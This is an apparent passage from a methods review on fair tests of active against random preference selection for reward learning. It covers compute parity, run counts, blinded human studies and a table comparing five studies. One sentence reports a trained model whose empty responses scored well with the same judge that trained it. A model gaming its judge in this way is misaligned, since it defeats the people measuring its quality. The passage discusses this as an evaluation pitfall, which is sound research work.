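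Two methods can receive the same number of answers but different amounts of training. In *RENEW*, a budget of 10,000 answers allowed 156 updates when the system compared two candidates at a time, but only 22 when it compared eight, because each update used more answers. *RENEW* therefore gave the random version the same number of answers per update. If active selection needs 20 times as much computing, the random version should be allowed the same amount, for example to train for longer or try more settings. Otherwise, the test should report how much computing each version used.

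Comparing active with random selection takes several runs of each selection rule, because win rates vary between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the average win rates of two rules must differ by about 6.8 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level with three runs per rule, or about 2.8 points with ten. Researchers should also tune an acquisition function's settings on separate data, so that a lucky choice of settings doesn't inflate its score.

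In a test with real raters, people should answer questions from the two systems being compared in random order, without knowing which is which. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) tested a system that matches people with a language model that suits them. The study hid the names of both systems and of the language models from its 41 participants. Each participant used both systems, so differences between people affected both systems equally. The other system was also adaptive, so the study can't show how well random selection would have done.

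Using recorded human choices is cheaper than asking live raters, which makes repeated runs affordable, but the system can learn only from questions that somebody has already asked. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) looks up an existing comparison that matches each question its system chooses, and draws a new prompt if there isn't one. Zhao and Jun also tested their rules on existing preference data.

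A test of active selection against random selection should use fresh questions, chosen at random and answered by people who did not take part in the training. When the same judge both trains a model and scores it, bad responses can score well, as with the empty responses that Beaver preferred. Benchmarks with known answers can reveal such a collapse, but they don't measure whether people like the responses.

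When the correct reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it. They did this in the user study for *CRED*, where 25 people were told what the robot was supposed to achieve and then chose between robot paths. The resulting score is precise, but it depends on how well people follow instructions as well as how well the system learns from their choices.

The table shows how five recent tests compare with some of these conditions.

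| Test | Who answered | Random selection with equal answers? | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model | Yes | The same reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Yes | Public benchmarks |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 versions | Yes | The same judges, plus public benchmarks |
| *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* | The same annotator for both sets | Yes | A public benchmark |
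| *Asking Smarter Questions* | People, with ten questions per task | No, it compared starting assumptions and explanations | The intended reward |

None of the five meets every condition. A full test on language models would be expensive. Ten runs of each rule, with 10,000 human answers per run, would need 200,000 answers and cost $20,000 to $140,000 at $0.10 to $0.70 per answer. A test on a robot task would be much cheaper. If 20 people each answered 15 questions from each rule at ten seconds per answer, the experiment would take less than two hours of rating time.
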